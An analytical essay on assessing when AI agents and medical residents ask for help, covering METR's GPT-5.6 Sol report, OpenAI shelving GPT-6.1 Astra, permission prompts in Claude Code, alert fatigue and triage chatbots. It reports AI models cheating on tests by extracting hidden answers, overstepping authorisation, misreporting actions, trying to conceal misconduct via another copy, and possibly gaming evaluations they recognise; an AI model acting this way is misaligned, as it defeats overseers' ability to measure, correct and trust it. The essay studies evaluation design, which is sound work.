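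More recent models still reason about being tested. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported substantial situational awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, though its June 2026 report gives no rate. METR found some of the model's misconduct reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected and disclosed it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection. It also wrote that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot settle whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A rising escalation score would be similarly hard to interpret.

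### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

METR set out to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

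| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Estimates from the same attempts therefore differ by a factor of more than 20. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

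Someone running an escalation test could face the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent asks the right question in 60 of 100 tasks, asks it in another 20 only after finding the tester's list of missing details, and asks nothing useful in the remaining 20. It scores 60% if the tester counts the 20 suspect questions as failures, 75% if she excludes those tasks, and 80% if she accepts the questions. Accepting them would be the worst choice for a developer who wants to know what the agent will do at work, where there is no list to find.

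METR's definition of cheating also depends on what the instructions forbid. The agent that split payments in the earlier example would be cheating if the company had banned splitting, but the case would be debatable if the company had not thought of it. The agent that escalated everything without reading it would not be cheating under any interpretation, even though its score is just as poor a measure of its judgement. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers might get different rates from the same model.

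### Scope as a condition of release

By September 2026, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns that included the model's failure to check with its user. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back for instructions, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

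Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The ask threshold describes the same trade-off, but here the developer has to make it for millions of different tasks. OpenAI had not yet investigated why the model overstepped, so it is unclear whether training against laziness was the cause.

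These accounts all draw on interviews and reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal*'s report did not name. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the model had stopped noticing when it needed permission or noticed and carried on.

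The decision puts scores for staying in scope to serious use, so OpenAI's researchers now have a strong reason to improve the next version's scores. They could do this by improving the model's judgement or by teaching it what the two evaluations reward.

### Deferring in order to gain autonomy

A resident can call a consultant tonight in the hope of working unsupervised next month. An AI agent that did the same would ask for help while its requests counted towards a decision about its independence, then stop once it was independent. No published experiment appears to show an agent doing this, so it remains an inference from findings about other behaviour, such as models taking fewer covert actions when they suspect a test. METR's report also mentions incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. This might serve a plan to gain autonomy,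 but it could equally be a way to finish the task at hand.

Selection could produce a similar pattern without foresight. If a company releases only versions that ask for permission in tests, some will pass because they ask in the right cases everywhere, and others because they respond to a feature that only tests have.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give an agent the same tasks under two conditions, telling it in one that a good record of asking leads to unsupervised work and in the other that the record has no effect. If the agent asked more in the first condition, it might just have taken the message as an instruction to ask. The researchers would therefore also need to check whether it asked less about equally risky tasks once it was working unsupervised.

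## What does too much asking do to the people who are asked?

A request for help prevents an error only if someone reviews it carefully. In the earlier worked example, the supervisor was always right, so an agent that asked about every case wasted her time but let no errors through. In practice, how carefully a supervisor answers may depend on how many requests she gets and how many of them turn out to matter.

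### Why a reviewer stops checking

Suppose an agent asks its manager to approve 100 payments, five of which contain a real problem. A careful check takes $1 worth of her time, and a mistaken payment loses $10. Checking is then worthwhile on average only if more than 10% of the requests contain a problem. Only 5% do, so she could reasonably approve them all unread. If the agent had sent her only 20 requests, including all five with problems, she would have had good reason to read each one.

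She has to learn these percentages from experience. If she starts by checking 20 of the 100 payments carefully, she has about a one in three chance of finding nothing wrong, in which case she may well stop reading.

In the table, she catches 90% of the problems put to her when she gets 20 requests and 50% when she gets 100. Both rates are invented to illustrate the effect.

| Payments the agent asks about | Problems among them | Problems she catches | Problems that get through |
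|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20, including every problem | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 20, including four of the problems | 4 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 20, including two of the problems | 2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 20 at random | 1 on average | 0.9 | 4.1 |

An agent that asks about 20 payments and overlooks one of the five problems lets fewer mistakes through than an agent that asks about every payment. With these catch rates, the 20 payments must include at least three of the problems for the selective agent to do better. An agent that picks 20 payments at random does much worse than one that asks about every payment, so asking less helps only if the agent can tell which payments are risky.

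The agent asked about every payment, so none of the mistakes in the first row is a silent error. It would get a perfect score on a test that counted only silent errors, even though the manager missed half of the problems.

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. The company suspects that many users approve by reflex, but also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review the prompts, because a reviewer who made no mistakes would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands were bad.

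Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back on some requests. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach.

An experiment provides better evidence of careless approval. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

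The fall fits the idea that repeated requests make people less attentive. But about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so repetition explains only part of the failure. Each tester saw one such command, so the early and late figures compare different people, and those who had reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have concentrated on finishing the coding task.

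Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but Anthropic does not report how many safe commands it blocked in that study. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so users may have been doing different work in each. All of these data come from Anthropic, which wants people to use its product with less supervision.

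Some users turn off approval requests altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. The share rises to over 40% with experience, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a repost of the study's main findings. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so many of them may be watching the work instead of approving each step.

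On the hardest tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The model generates those questions itself, but the 97% approval rate is for prompts triggered by the software's permission rules. That rate is therefore weak evidence of how carefully people answer an agent that asks because it is unsure.

### Medication alerts

Hospitals have had a similar problem for much longer. Prescribing software warns doctors when, for example, a new drug may interact with another one or the patient has a recorded allergy. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. For drug-interaction alerts alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical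 decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, put the rate at 79.8%.

Many overrides are sound, because the patient has taken the drug safely before or the doctor plans to monitor its effects. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. In one study of outpatient care, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. The experts considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. (The review's summary gives 27% as the lowest figure for kidney alerts, which doesn't match this entry in its table.)

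Almost identical override rates can therefore hide very different judgement, and the 97% approval rate in Claude Code has the same problem. Inappropriate overrides can do harm. Five of the 23 studies measured harmful drug effects, and the review lists an increase after inappropriate overrides in all five.

The alerts themselves are often irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts overall was probably higher.

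Clinicians might stop responding to alerts because too many arrive together or because familiar ones lose their effect over time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Besides showing alerts, the clinicians' software reminded them about recommended care, such as vaccines. For each additional reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, and clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

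These results suggest that the number of reminders in a visit matters more than how long a clinician has been seeing them. However, Ancker and colleagues did not assess whether each reminder should have been accepted. If the fifth reminder in a visit is usually less useful than the first, a careful clinician would also accept a smaller share of reminders in visits that have more of them.

A resident's phone call may hold a consultant's attention better than an automatic alert, because she knows the caller and can ask questions. But after three needless calls in one night, she may agree to whatever the resident proposes on the fourth so that she can go back to sleep.

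### Chatbots that refer too many people and too few

A health chatbot escalates when it tells someone to see a doctor or go to an emergency department. It over-triages when it recommends more urgent care than the case needs, and under-triages when it recommends less. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's health service under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%) and over-triaged problems that people could have monitored at home in 83 of 128 (65%). The service sent none of the non-urgent cases to an emergency department, and most of the excess referrals were for a scheduled appointment.

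Some of those referrals were a reasonable way to get missing information. When a message described only the symptoms of a sore throat, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, often to check for a bacterial infection. The chatbot never advised this when the message included a negative test for that infection. Across all the non-urgent cases, over-triage fell from 95% to 34% when the messages included test results and other measurements.

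The emergency figure is less secure because it comes from four case descriptions, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, each in 16 versions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each to six other models. The models under-triaged in 17% of responses to the original prompt, which required them to choose one of four letters. With a more natural message, they under-triaged in 50% of responses when they answered in free text and 21% when they answered with a letter. Every free-text answer scored as under-triage had recommended same-day care, which the scorers put in the category for care within 24 to 48 hours.

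*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* benchmarked three newer chatbots on questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses from each. The table gives the results.

| Chatbot | Over-triage | Under-triage | Under-triage in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.7% | 9.3% | 16% |
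| Grok 4.1 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 22% |

Grok had the highest rates of both under-triage and over-triage, although the differences in over-triage could easily be due to chance. If the chatbots differed only in how cautious they were, the one with the most under-triage should have had the least over-triage. A better ability to distinguish cases would explain ChatGPT's results more easily than a lower threshold for referral.

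A chatbot's stated confidence may not help a clinic find the chatbot's mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged and in 95.6% of all rated responses.

Chatbots can change how people judge whether they need medical care. In the randomised trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants correctly recognised 16.3% of the cases suitable for self-care before using ChatGPT and 8.1% afterwards. The share of emergencies they recognised rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Among participants who used Ada, a symptom-checking app, recognition of self-care cases rose from 13.1% to 36.9%. The trial measured judgements about cases, not visits to doctors, but the change after using ChatGPT would tend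 to send more people to clinics unnecessarily.

### What a trainee loses by asking

Needless requests can also deprive trainees of practice. Suppose a resident has a 12% chance of error when she handles a certain kind of case alone. If an interruption loses 1 point and an error loses 10, she loses 1.2 points on average by acting alone and 1 by asking, so she should ask. But if she always asks before making up her mind, she may still have a 12% chance of error a year later.

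Now suppose that handling ten such cases alone would reduce her risk to 4%. Handling those ten alone would lose 2 more in total than asking, but each later case would lose only 0.4 instead of 1, so she would make up the difference within four more cases. These numbers are also invented, but they show that the ask threshold can be too low for a learner if it accounts only for the current case.

The first ten patients would bear extra risk for the benefit of later ones, which a hospital may not accept. The resident can avoid this by deciding what she would do before she calls, as the Brisbane trainee did when she had already decided to send a patient to hospital. She practises making the decision, and the consultant can correct it before it harms anyone. The call still takes the consultant's time, and it works only if he listens to her plan before giving his own.

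Asking is also a way to learn, especially when the resident needs a fact she could not have worked out. The evidence that needless requests reduce learning is indirect, because neither Wiese and colleagues' review of supervised training nor the experiments with the geometry tutor measured that effect.

An AI agent loses less from missed practice, because ordinary work does not change its parameters. The lost practice would matter only if its developer used the results of its attempts for further training, or if the agent kept notes on them.

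### When an error cannot be undone

Defenders of frequent asking can reply that a few wasted minutes matter much less than a death or a deleted database. Ramaswamy and colleagues make this argument about triage, where a patient whose emergency is missed may miss out on life-saving treatment, while over-triage mainly increases the use of health services. If an error causes 10,000 times as much loss as an interruption, the ask threshold is 0.01%, and an agent should ask whenever its risk of error is higher than that.

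This reply assumes that the reviewer keeps paying attention. In the payments example, the agent that asked about everything let 2.5 mistakes through, and the one that overlooked a problem let 1.4 through. If each mistake cost 10,000, the losses would be 25,000 and 14,000, so higher stakes would make selective asking more important. But if the manager still caught 90% of the problems among 100 requests, only 0.5 mistakes would get through, and the reply would hold because asking about everything would be the safer policy.

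Higher stakes give the person being asked more reason to check. If each mistake causes a loss of 10,000, reading every request is worthwhile even when only one in a thousand contains a problem. It is uncertain whether people respond this way. Anthropic's testers approved clearly dangerous commands, but they had little to lose in the environment they were working in.

Limiting the reply to irreversible actions avoids much of the difficulty. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that only a tiny fraction of the agent actions in Anthropic's February study were irreversible. An agent could therefore ask about every such action without sending many requests, provided it asked about little else. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

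Someone still has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Deleting the inactive accounts is obviously irreversible if nobody has a backup. Treating the surgical patient's pain and looking again in an hour seems easy to reverse, but if the bowel is leaking, the resident can't undo the delay.

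## How can asking for help be assessed with less distortion?

A hospital that counted a resident's phone calls for help and sent the count to the promotions committee would encourage most of the distortions described so far. It could reduce them by changing who judges the calls, which calls it leaves to the resident's judgement, or what it counts. Developers of AI agents have some of the same options, and a few that hospitals lack. Under any of these designs, a resident or an agent could still find some way to score well without good judgement.

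### Separating the coach from the judge

Residents hold back or polish their questions partly because the person who answers may later assess their performance. A training programme can reduce this pressure by having some people coach residents and others assess them. It can also base important decisions on many small assessments, each meant to have low stakes, so that no single awkward phone call decides the outcome. Medical educators call this programmatic assessment.

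Trainees often don't believe that the stakes are low. Schut, Driessen and colleagues (2018), in *Stakes in the eye of the beholder*, interviewed 26 students and residents in five such programmes. How high the stakes felt depended most on their sense of control, including whether they could influence the result and improve afterwards. *Understanding the influence of teacher–learner relationships on learners’ assessment perception* (Schut, van Tartwijk and colleagues, 2019), which analyses the same interviews further, reports that learners knew any encounter could affect the final decision, which is true in a pooled system.

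Pooling assessments seems to help a little. Among the 27 studies in *Where the rubber meets the road* (Schut, Maggio and colleagues, 2020), a couple found that having many assessments lowered the perceived stakes of each one. But numerical scales and grades made assessments feel like verdicts, and the extra forms created so much work that some learners became reluctant to ask busy teachers for feedback. None of the studies measured whether doctors' performance or patients' outcomes improved.

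Collecting more ratings also doesn't correct a bias that they all share. Suppose asking for help lowers a rating by one point. A resident who asks in half of her encounters will average half a point lower than if she never asked, whether the committee has ten ratings or 200. Averaging more ratings reduces the random error in her score, but she still has the same reason not to ask.

Trust in the assessor may matter more than the number of assessments. For *How Trainees Come to Trust Supervisors in Workplace-Based Assessment*, Castanelli, Weller and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee anaesthetists in Australia and New Zealand. The trainees gave any supervisor some initial trust based on their role and reputation, but deeper trust depended above all on the supervisor's benevolence. One trainee trusted a supervisor who ran tutorials in her own time, and felt sure that a poor assessment would not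 be "disastrous" for their relationship. With supervisors like this, trainees could drop what one called a "veneer" and talk openly. Short rotations between hospitals don't allow enough time for such trust to develop. Castanelli and colleagues conclude that trainees would be unwise to treat every assessment as a chance to learn.

The trusted supervisors were also assessors, which complicates the case for separation. In *Are we generating more assessments without added value?*, a programme trained outsiders to assess a basic surgical skill. Many surgical trainees doubted the outsiders' expertise and wanted their own teachers to assess and coach them. Some mentors in *Multiple‐role mentoring* also thought the two roles supported each other.

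In contrast, *Reimagining the Clinical Competency Committee to Enhance Education* argues that a coach who also evaluates loses trainees' trust. *Processing multisource feedback during residency under the guidance of a non-medical coach* (Buis, Eckenhausen and ten Cate, 2018) studied 43 residents who discussed colleagues' feedback reports with a psychologist before seeing their programme director. Thirty-two preferred always to share such reports with a coach, and nine preferred to do so when the feedback or their relationship with the director was less favourable. All 43 had chosen coaching, so they may not be typical.

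*How We Built Workplace Based Assessment-for-Learning in Irish GP Training* (Hanley, McSwiney and colleagues, 2025) describes a national scheme in which a trainee's main mentor gives feedback and a committee makes the important decisions. Mentors on the committee take no part in decisions about their own trainees. The separation is only partial, because the committee sees the mentor's ratings and most of its members are educational supervisors, who also hold supportive reviews with trainees twice a year. Nearly all trainees used the system, but Hanley and colleagues do not report whether it changed how they asked for help.

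Trainees can still choose what a coach or committee sees. In the coaching programme described in *A Developmental Approach to Internal Medicine Residency Education*, residents tended to pick straightforward patients for observation and worried that their coaches were really evaluators. After six months the programme relied less on direct observation.

A programme could go further and keep coaching records private, but Ryan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment Fit for (More Than One) Purpose?*, doubt that any record can be free of stakes. A coach who learns that a resident repeatedly failed to call about deteriorating patients may have to tell someone, and the resident may feel betrayed if nobody explained this beforehand. A second set of records also takes time that supervisors may not have. Ryan and colleagues would rather programmes tell trainees exactly how, when and why they will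 use each assessment than call it low-stakes.

### Agreeing in advance when to call

A resident may stay silent because she has misjudged what the consultant wants to know. In *Page Me if You Need Me*, a survey of 79 residents and 35 senior doctors, the two groups disagreed about supervision in five of six common situations involving serious illness. A written list of events that always require a call removes this uncertainty. It also protects the resident's reputation, because nobody can treat a compulsory call as a sign of weakness.

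Surgeons at four Harvard teaching hospitals introduced such a list after a study of what residents did without one. For *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009), researchers asked residents on randomly selected services about critical events. Residents had not told the attending surgeon (the American equivalent of a consultant) about 26 of the 80 events identified (33%). They thought contact was unnecessary for safe care in 61 of the 80, yet 18 of the 54 conversations that took place changed the patient's treatment.

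These totals do not prove that the residents were wrong about which calls mattered. Only 26 events went unreported, so residents must have discussed at least 35 of the 61 events that they thought needed no call. That leaves up to 19 conversations that they considered necessary, and all 18 changes in treatment could have come from those.

The new list covered events such as a move to intensive care, an unplanned blood transfusion and a new abnormal heart rhythm. Residents received it on a pocket card, with periodic reminders. Arriaga, Elbardissi and colleagues (2010), in *A Policy-based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns in Inpatient Surgical Care*, then found that residents had failed to report one of 47 critical events (2%). With so few events, the true rate could be as high as about 11%, still far below 33%. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at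 the hospitals may have contributed. If the researchers again relied on residents' accounts, some residents may also have been unwilling to admit breaking a new rule.

The list probably protects patients, although the researchers measured communication and changes in treatment, not deaths or complications. It also leads to calls that change nothing, which was true of about two thirds of the conversations. Although a missed compulsory call is still informative, once residents report 46 of 47 events, a completed call shows that they know the rule but reveals little about their judgement.

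Assessors can still observe judgement in the cases that the list leaves to the trainee. According to MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication*, the Harvard triggers included a trainee's own concern, even without a particular clinical event. The patient with the fast pulse might qualify only on that ground. An assessor who wants to assess judgement should therefore record these calls separately from those that a specific event required.

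A resident can still game a precise limit. If the rule requires a call for a pulse above 120, she can write down 118 or delay measuring it again. Rules for attending doctors have drawbacks too. Stony Brook Medicine, a US hospital system, forbids them to mock residents for calling or to question whether a call was necessary. This should make residents less afraid to call, but it could also stop an attending doctor from explaining that a borderline potassium result could have waited.

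For AI agents, a developer can build the rule into the software, for example by blocking account deletions until a person approves them. The agent then needs no judgement to comply, so an escalation test should not give it credit for asking.

### Auditing the cases where nobody asked

A log of calls for help leaves out the mistakes a resident or agent makes without asking. To find them, someone has to review cases in which the resident or agent didn't ask. Checking a random sample of these cases also counteracts the temptation to look independent, because a mistake made without asking might be found.

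Suppose an auditor checks 60 such cases and finds no errors. The true silent error rate could still be above zero, because the auditor may have been lucky. If the rate is p, the chance that all 60 cases are sound is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

If an auditor finds no errors in 60 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 5%. With no errors, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so the auditor needs about 300 error-free cases to bring it down to 1% and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. If one of the 60 cases contains an error, the bound rises to 7.7%.

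The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she notices only 70% of them, finding none in 60 cases gives an upper bound of 7%. She also needs to choose the cases at random, because those that lead to complaints are not typical.

An audit of this size can reveal a serious problem but cannot rank residents precisely. In the earlier worked example, 3.5% of silent cases went wrong when asking was unscored, and 6.1% went wrong under the penalty of 2. Across 60 audited cases, those rates would produce about two and four errors on average, a difference small enough that chance could easily reverse the order.

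The Harvard research shows why it helps to start from cases. The researchers asked about critical events whether or not a resident had phoned, so they found 26 in which the resident had not, which a call log would have missed. They did not establish how often not phoning was an error. That would have required a senior surgeon to review the care. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing 60 cases takes 15 hours.

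Residents who expect audits could write longer notes to make their decisions look careful, or make a brief call about a doubtful case so that it is no longer eligible for audit. Auditors can reduce this second problem by also sampling some cases with brief calls. But if auditors punish residents for not calling and ignore needless calls, they will push everyone towards asking too much.

### Including tasks with nothing to ask about

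To count needless requests, testers need tasks that a competent person could finish without help, which HiL-Bench lacks.

A test could include 50 tasks with a missing detail and 50 complete ones. A simple score is the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asks about the missing detail, minus the share of complete tasks on which it asks anything. An agent that always asks scores 0 (100% − 100%), as does one that never asks (0% − 0%). An agent that asks about the missing detail on 80% of the incomplete tasks and asks something on 10% of the complete ones scores 70%.

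The tasks are best written in pairs. One version of the specification defines "inactive" as ninety days without a login, and the other leaves the word undefined. If everything else is identical, an agent cannot score well by responding to the task's length or to the word "delete".

The mix of tasks still affects how to read the result. In the test, the agent that scores 70% asks 45 questions, 40 of them useful. Suppose only 5% of tasks in ordinary work have a gap. Out of 1,000 tasks, the same agent would ask 40 useful questions and 95 needless ones, so about 30% of its questions would be useful, compared with 89% in the test. Developers should therefore report both rates and estimate the burden on users from the mix of tasks they actually have.

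Writing complete tasks costs money because reviewers have to confirm that nothing important is missing. An agent could also learn to recognise traces of editing, such as an awkward sentence where someone removed a definition.

With trainees, this design works mainly in simulations, where examiners know in advance that the patient is stable. On a real ward, a call isn't needless just because the patient turns out to be well, since the resident could not have known that. Even in a simulation, residents may suspect a trap and call just in case. Trainees can also learn from confirming a correct decision, so examiners might count such calls for feedback without deducting marks.

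### Scoring the total result

Another approach is to stop rewarding or penalising requests as such and score what they are for. With the losses from the worked example, the score would be

total loss = 10 × errors + 1 × interruptions.

An agent that minimises this total will use the 10% ask threshold from that example, and it gains nothing by asking only for show or by staying silent to look capable. If an agent also states its confidence, a proper scoring rule can reward it for doing so honestly.

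The argument for this design is theoretical, and its main weakness is that serious errors are rare. Suppose one resident behaves like the unscored agent in the worked example and another behaves like the agent under the penalty of 2. Over 100 cases, their expected losses are 48 and 63, but the number of errors varies so much by chance that the better resident would have the higher total loss about three times in ten. With 1,000 cases each, this would happen about once in 25 comparisons. Testers can run an agent on 1,000 tasks, but a resident may not face that many comparable decisions before the committee meets.

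Someone also has to decide how many interruptions are as bad as one error, and a hospital that sets this number too low will teach residents not to wake consultants even when they should. The score should count the supervisor's time as well as the number of interruptions, since an agent could otherwise put five questions into one long message and have it counted as a single interruption. It should also count other people's time, including nurses', so that residents can't improve their scores by taking their questions to nurses instead.

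Outcome scores also reward having easy cases. A resident with the sickest patients will have more errors and need more help, so a fair comparison has to adjust for risk. But that adjustment gives residents a reason to describe patients as sicker than they are. Scoring outcomes may also make residents less willing to report mistakes that nobody else has noticed.

### Keeping some measures out of training and selection

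If a developer uses an asking score as a training reward, a higher score no longer shows whether the agent has become better at asking for help or has learned what earns a high score. The developer can keep a second measure as a check, provided they don't also use it to reward the agent during training or to choose between versions.

Even if nobody sees or leaks the tasks in a hidden test, its scores can mislead a developer who keeps using them to choose between versions of an agent. Suppose 20 versions all ask correctly in 70% of cases, and the test has 100 tasks. Luck alone will spread their scores, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. The best of the 20 will score about 79% on average, so the developer will release it believing that it is about nine points better than it is.

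Repeated testing makes this worse. If the developer changes the winner slightly, tests it again and keeps whatever raises the score, each result reveals a little about those 100 tasks. After many rounds, the final version fits the tasks' particular wording and mistakes. A new set of 100 tasks would expose most of this, because luck on the old tasks does not carry over.

New tasks would not expose a flaw they share with the training tasks, such as HiL-Bench's lack of fully specified tasks. The check should therefore use a different kind of measure from the training score, such as an audit of cases in ordinary work where no one asked for help. Evaluation awareness, where an agent recognizes a test and behaves differently, is another reason to look beyond tests, even hidden ones.

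The developer can keep a hidden test useful for longer by running it rarely, replacing its tasks and having an outside body reveal only whether a version passed. But even pass-or-fail results leak information if the developer keeps submitting new versions until one passes. Results that could never stop a release would stay undistorted but serve little purpose. Each use therefore makes the test slightly less reliable, so the developer has to save it for decisions that justify that loss.

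### What suits residents and what suits agents

| Design | For trainees | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Coach separate from judge | Useful if they have time to build trust | Little use, unless the agent can tell who is assessing it |
| Rules for when to ask | Useful for dangerous events | Useful, and software can enforce them |
| Audits of silence | Practical in small samples | Practical in large samples if checking is cheap |
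| Tasks with nothing to ask | Mostly limited to simulations | Well suited, since testers can create paired tasks |
| Total results | Too noisy for judging individuals | Well suited to repeated runs |
| Measures kept out of training and selection | Secrecy may damage trust | Essential when developers train on asking |

For both trainees and agents, the most relevant evidence would come from ordinary work that nobody has prepared for inspection. *Validity in work-based assessment* (2013) suggests that workplace assessment may come closest to showing how people usually perform, though using such assessment for important decisions is disputed. A developer can sample an agent's logs without warning it, but the logs may contain a user's private files, so the user's permission still matters.

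Observing residents unannounced raises harder questions about privacy and consent. Hospitals could now record conversations, movements and keystrokes, and use AI to turn them into assessments. Ryan and colleagues warn that trainees could feel under constant surveillance, and that patients may need to consent to the use of their data for education. A recording of a resident asking a nurse whether to phone the consultant would also capture the nurse, who is not being assessed, and perhaps details of the patient's illness.

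A hospital could tell everyone that it audits a random sample of cases without saying which ones. Residents would know about the audits but could not prepare for a particular one. Their consent would still be weak if refusing could harm their careers, so the hospital would need to limit which data it collects, who can see them and how long it keeps them. Recording private conversations could also stop residents from asking nurses for help.
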